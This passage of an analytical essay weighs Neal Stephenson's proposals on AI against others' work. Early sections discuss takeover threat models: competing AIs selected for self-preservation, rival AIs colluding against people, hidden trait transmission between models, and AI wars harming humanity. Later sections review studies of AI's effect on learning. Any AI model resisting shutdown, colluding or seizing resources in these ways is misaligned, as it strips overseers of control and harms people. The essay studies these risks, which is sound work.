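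Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology, web browsers, suggests that competition can also turn out well. Internet Explorer became slow and insecure, and people left it for Chrome. Browsers improved because users could tell good ones from bad ones and were free to switch. Hendrycks would answer that an AI can also spread by merely appearing useful, and the flattering ChatGPT model is a small example. So how competition among AIs turns out depends a lot on who selects them and what those people can see about them.

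This makes the predator AIs look like a bad idea. Users would no longer be the only ones selecting which AIs survive. Stephenson's predators would try to cut off other AIs' power and scare away their investors, so the survivors would be the AIs that kept running and kept their funding anyway. The predators would therefore select for self-preservation, which Hendrycks lists among the traits he fears most because it makes an AI hard to shut down.

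Hendrycks does suggest that cooperating AIs, with help from people, could band together against any AI that tried to seize power. He calls this group a "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and models it on human groups. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that people keep would-be tyrants in check by ganging up on them, which monkeys mostly fail to do. Hendrycks thinks such a coalition may be the best defense against a selfish AI, but it would be useless if one AI became stronger than all the others combined.

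Relying on rival AIs for protection would be worse than useless if they colluded against people. Hendrycks would guard against this by making the AIs depend on people for something, but he admits that people may have little to offer. Rival AIs may also be less independent than they look, since many learn from similar data. Brin mentions cases in which language models passed traits to models they were training through hidden signals in the data, even after being told not to. If a fault spreads that way, models could fail together without colluding.

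### The moa and the eagle

Even if the rivals never collude and none of them wins, people could still suffer badly, because a balance between powerful AIs only has to protect the AIs. Christiano thought that war between AIs was the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. An AI gives up almost nothing by leaving people alone in peacetime, but during a war, being a few days faster could win it a much larger share of everything, so it might take whatever people were living on.

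This puts Stephenson's two hopes in conflict. An AI can most safely ignore people when nothing threatens it, but competition is supposed to ensure that something always does. Soares doubts that a fight over resources would last long, because he suspects that a single AI could gain a decisive advantage. In that case, competition wouldn't have prevented dominance either.

New Zealand's moa are a better test of Stephenson's second hope than *Tyrannosaurus rex* is. These nine species of flightless birds had lived for a very long time alongside their main predator, Haast's eagle, the largest eagle known. Polynesian settlers arrived in about 1300, and by about 1450 all nine species were extinct.

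The settlers killed the moa for food, not out of hatred, and the birds had no defense against hunters with tools, fire and dogs. Competition between eagles and moa had not prepared either for a far more capable newcomer. Rivalry between groups of settlers wouldn't have protected the moa, since one group could eat any bird that another spared. Hendrycks makes the same point about fishing fleets. The eagle died out at around the same time, probably because its food had gone, which makes it a closer parallel than the moa to people in the mite scenario.

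Islands are an extreme case. Africa kept far more of its large animals, perhaps because they evolved alongside humans who were slowly becoming better hunters. That gives some support to the idea that people would be safer if AI advanced gradually. People also have an advantage that the moa lacked, because they are building the AIs themselves and can decide how to build them. New Zealanders now work hard to protect the kiwi, much as Christiano's argument would predict, but the moa died out centuries before this concern developed.

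### Guard dogs

A reader who commented under Stephenson's essay suggested a more modest use for competition between AIs. The reader noted that AI companies already compete with each other, and that hackers and fraudsters are presumably working on their models. The reader thought public money would do more good if governments paid companies to test government systems continuously with AI tools and reveal their weak points, which might even produce "network guard dog" intelligences.

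The suggestion keeps the useful part of Stephenson's idea and removes most of the danger. A system's owner agrees to the test and learns the results, and the AIs that do well are those that find weaknesses for someone who wants to fix them. The need for such testing was clear by the spring of 2026. Brin describes a worldwide scramble after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model extremely good at finding security flaws, with some people hurrying to repair their systems and others hoping to exploit the flaws.

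Better defenses would make it harder for any AI, or anyone using one, to take over a government's computers, but they wouldn't stop AIs from outbidding people for land and energy. Because Claude's break-ins happened during security tests, a government that took up the idea would first have to check what its testers' AIs could reach.

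## Whether relying on AI makes people less capable

Stephenson's worry about students and his advice that people stay fit to compete are parts of one argument. If tools weaken the abilities they replace, AI will weaken people's ability to think. Students who let AI do everything will then grow up helpless and do badly among other intelligences.

The early steps of the argument are easier to defend than the later ones. Nearly all the evidence is about students learning less from their homework, which can happen without their becoming helpless.

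### Amputees and Eloi

In *Understanding Media* (1964), McLuhan wrote that any invention or technology is an "extension or self-amputation" of our bodies. Stephenson paraphrases this as the claim that every augmentation is also an amputation, but McLuhan was writing more about numbness than lost skill. He borrowed from medical research on stress the idea that the nervous system protects itself by cutting off feeling from an overloaded part of the body. He thought people similarly go numb to whatever they have extended through a machine.

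We can't tell from this whether students who use ChatGPT will forget how to write. Stephenson relies on the more ordinary idea that abilities fade or never develop if people don't use them. Still, numbness would make the problem worse, since people who have stopped noticing an ability may not notice its decline.

Stephenson had already used the Eloi in his 1999 essay *In the Beginning... Was the Command Line*, where he reversed their relationship with the Morlocks. In H. G. Wells's story, the Morlocks are underground workers who feed the Eloi and then eat them. In Stephenson's essay, the Morlocks were the minority who read books, understood how things worked and were in charge, while everybody else was an Eloi who got the gist through the mass media and friendly graphical interfaces that the Morlocks made for them.

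Stephenson's New Zealand talk leaves out the Morlocks, who maintain the machines in H.G. Wells's *The Time Machine*. Hardly anyone could rebuild a phone or make an antibiotic from scratch, but society copes because a few people know how to do each part. AI would be more dangerous than earlier conveniences if it also kept new specialists from learning these skills. Studies of programmers and doctors therefore bear more directly on Stephenson's fear than studies of school essays do.

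### Learning less

Stephenson calls the harm "easy to measure". That is true if researchers test people without AI, but many haven't. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticizes a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to measure student learning but reported "academic performance" instead. The average gain was large, enough to lift a middling student above about three quarters of the comparison group, but a student using a chatbot can hand in better work without learning anything.

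Hamsa Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem in a trial at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, published in 2025. Some students practiced math with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, others used a version with safeguards that guided them through hints, and a control group had only textbooks and notes. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse on an exam without it, a drop that the safeguards largely prevented.

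*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which cites that trial, looks for the same effect in everyday use. Using data from a commercial math platform, it compares problems that AI could easily do for students with problems it couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the problems AI could easily do and learned less from them. *PAUSE* (2026), which reviews such research, says the data covered 3.2 million interactions over ten years and reports lasting harm to performance on later supervised questions. Because nobody assigned these students to use AI, the study comes closest to checking what the teachers told Stephenson, but the researchers had to infer AI use from the pattern of results.

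The evidence on future Morlocks, the people who would keep the technology running, comes from Anthropic. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. They weren't significantly faster at the tasks, and on a quiz immediately afterwards, without AI, they scored about four points lower out of 27 than the others (the paper reports a 17% difference). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

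Shen and Tamkin had difficulty keeping AI out of their comparison group. In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite stricter warnings. They then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. The harm is therefore easy to measure only when participants are monitored, which rather supports Stephenson's case for supervised exams.

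Other trials have found no harm, or a benefit. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares experiments in which people were tested without AI. In one of them, unrestricted AI tutoring raised exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. Restricted access produced a smaller gain that could have been due to chance, which is evidence against concluding from the Turkish trial that safeguards are always better. Participants had an incentive to do well on the exam, which may have encouraged them to use the tutor for learning. In a programming trial, two AI tools improved students' work on an exercise but made almost no difference to what they learned.

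Some of the gains have lasted for weeks. *Climate-control ChatGPT for EFL writing and AI literacy* followed people learning to write in English as a foreign language and tested them without AI four weeks after the lessons. On a 20-point scale, those who had used a ChatGPT with safeguards had improved by 3.2 points, those with ordinary ChatGPT by 1.8, and those without ChatGPT by 0.9. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* studied 274 people doing math problems. Those who got hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those who got no help improved by less than 2%.

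*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled ten studies of programming education and found an average learning gain of 0.14 standard deviations. The uncertainty ranged from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47, so the true average could be a small harm or a fairly useful benefit. The results varied a lot, and some of the variation may depend on whether students could still use AI during the test.

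Much seems to depend on what people ask the AI to do. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and found that seven programmers had asked only conceptual questions. They averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who had the AI write everything averaged 39% and finished only a few minutes sooner. The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so perhaps the better learners were more likely to ask conceptual questions in the first place.

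"Learn nothing" is therefore too strong a description of students who use AI. The Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than the others, which is a serious loss but far from learning nothing. The description may be nearly true of a student who pastes in every question and copies out every answer, and the teachers Stephenson reads presumably see many such students. He recommends a Reddit forum for teachers as a source, and teachers with nothing to complain about have less reason to post there.

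### Trying less

In his June 2025 talk in San Francisco, Stephenson cited one study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). The study recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, but it did not measure learning. Activity in different parts of the brain was least closely linked in the ChatGPT group, who also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting them. In a fourth session, 18 people returned and swapped conditions, and those who now had to write without ChatGPT still showed signs of being less engaged.

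Stephenson said that the results "weren't terribly surprising" but that having hard data was valuable. He was right not to be surprised, because people who take the elevator use their legs less on the way up. But measuring their leg muscles during the ride won't show whether they can still climb stairs.

The data are also weaker than he suggested. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a commentary on the study, calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants. They note that the paper contradicts itself about which group quoted its essays better in the fourth session, and that it describes up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings too vaguely to check. They also doubt that reciting a sentence from an essay shows much about learning. The search engine group quoted as well as the group with no tools, which doesn't fit the idea that handing over more work always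 does more harm.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that AI affects effort. Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people online for three trials, let some of them use GPT-5 on fraction or reading problems for about ten minutes, and then took it away without warning. In the first trial, the AI group solved 57% of the final fraction problems, compared with 74% for the control group. But the researchers had excluded people who did too badly in the practice round, which weak students could easily get through with AI. When they screened people with a test beforehand instead, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

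In the reading trial, the AI group got 76% of the questions right and the control group got 89%. The AI group also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the control group. In the improved fractions trial, however, the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do.

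These participants got the same pay whether they answered correctly, answered wrongly or skipped, so they had little reason to persist. Some may simply have been annoyed to lose the AI that had been giving them answers. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately, so we don't know whether the effect lasts an hour or builds up over years. They do make a good case for caring about skills that look safe to hand over, since a child who relies on a calculator for fractions and never understands them will struggle with algebra.

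### Losing a skill

"Amputation" is a better word for losing a skill than for never learning it, since a student who never learned the skill had nothing to lose. There is much less research on people losing skills they already had.

The main example is a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI that points out possible growths during the examination. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

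If AI caused the drop, experienced doctors became noticeably worse at a life-saving task within months. But Budzyń and colleagues didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. The finding also concerns only examinations without AI. A hospital could respond by using AI in every examination, which might benefit patients but would make the doctors even more dependent on it.

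### Blank paper

Supervised exams would deal with part of this, but Stephenson soon doubted that schools could bring back the handwritten exams he had proposed. He had also become more worried about the problem, saying in his June talk that conventional education had "essentially stopped functioning".

Students' poor handwriting needn't rule out such exams, as long as students can't use AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests that doesn't enforce limits on AI. He matched them with entrants to two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. His results suggest that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to help them practice and screen out those who use it in place of practice. Students who can't write by hand could take exams on locked-down computers in a supervised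 room, which could do much the same screening. Someone would still have to supervise the room and mark the answers.

*Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* points out that many universities often still hold supervised, closed-book exams, and that the risk lies in online courses and work students do at home. It suggests in-person exams for courses that mainly test memorized facts, and recommends that teachers design unsupervised assignments on the assumption that students will use AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025, the month of Stephenson's talk, that several American universities were selling many more blue books, the paper booklets students write exams in.

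Stephenson presumably hopes that students who know they will take exams without AI will do their own homework. That seems plausible for grades that matter, and the tutoring trial with the incentivized exam supports it a little. But the Turkish students also took their exam without AI, and those with the ordinary chatbot still practiced badly. Students who don't realize that they aren't learning may find out only from the final exam, when it is too late to change how they study.

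### Learning by failing

In *Emerson, AI, and The Force*, Stephenson asks what schools should teach. He had hoped to find an answer in Ralph Waldo Emerson's essay *Self-Reliance*, which he loved in his twenties. When he reread it, he decided that its advice to trust your own insights suits people as well educated as Emerson and is "rubbish" for everyone else. He had followed that advice himself as a young man and written a novel so bad that he says nobody should ever publish it.

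Stephenson settles on a different kind of self-reliance, the confidence that you have a fighting chance against whatever obstacles come up. People gain it by trying difficult things and sometimes failing, preferably with good mentors and friends in the same position. He thinks the most insidious thing about AI is that it solves the problem first, so its users never have to recover from failure. They also don't understand how it reached the solution.

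Shen and Tamkin's results fit this account quite well, since the programmers who had to fix their own errors learned more. Liu and colleagues' results fit it too, but we can't learn much about people's character from ten minutes of work on fractions.

Stephenson sees no reason in principle why AI couldn't make students more self-reliant. He describes a commercial obstacle, which is that the industry raises money by showing that its products solve problems. The trials with safeguards suggest that he is right about the principle. Liu and colleagues are less hopeful. They call tutors that hold back answers "band-aids", because AI makes it so tempting to hand over the work. A student who gets only a hint from the school's tutor can open another chatbot.

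The historian Niall Ferguson has a plan that would limit that temptation for part of each day. In what he calls the Cloister, students would read books and talk with teachers and each other without electronics. At other times, in the Starship, they would make full use of AI and the internet. Stephenson thinks this would work if schools could do it. Unlike exams, it would protect the hours when students learn, but it would take much more of teachers' time, and Stephenson had just described teachers as overstretched.

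### Who gains

Some people learn more with AI. A reader who works with exceptional young people in science and technology commented under the Emerson essay that self-taught learners can now reach the frontier of a field much more easily. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports on a survey of 331 software developers at Microsoft. About 37% described doing work that had previously been beyond them, and developers also said they had learned new skills. These are people's own accounts, and someone who can do a task with AI may not be able to do it without AI.

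Stephenson could accept all of this, because it matches his novel *The Diamond Age*, in which three girls receive copies of the Primer. Two lose interest, while the third gains nearly superhuman abilities. He says the internet turned out much the same way, in that it let anyone learn almost anything, but many people preferred to watch TikTok for eight hours a day. If AI follows this pattern, it will widen the gap between people who want to learn and people who don't, and a trial's average result will describe neither group very well.

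Another reader objected that Stephenson gives schools too much credit. The reader wrote that schools didn't teach self-reliance before language models either, and that "we simply don't know how to educate most people". A third, the parent of teenagers, saw AI as the latest stage of a decline that began with social media and got worse with remote learning during the pandemic. Both comments are fair reasons not to blame AI for everything teachers complain about. But the trials compare students with and without AI in the same schools or on the same tasks, so bad schooling in general can't explain the differences between the groups.

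The last step in Stephenson's argument, from learning to competing, has the least evidence. Even an excellent education wouldn't let people outthink the AIs in his eyelash-mite scenario. Someone who uses AI sparingly may also be at a disadvantage against other people, who will be using it. The Silicon Valley engineer who expected experienced people with AI to keep pulling ahead claimed to be 100 times more productive with AI agents and said that junior engineers gained less.

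That suggests learning a skill properly before handing it over to AI, which is milder advice than avoiding AI and easier to follow. It also depends on beginners having somewhere to learn. Stephenson discussed education and the loss of entry-level jobs to AI with the columnist Megan McArdle in The Washington Post's *The sci-fi writer who predicted the future* (2025). In the October 2026 conversation that Rose describes, he also talked about which work he chooses not to outsource. A junior programmer whose employer expects them to work as fast as AI allows may not have the same choice as an established novelist.
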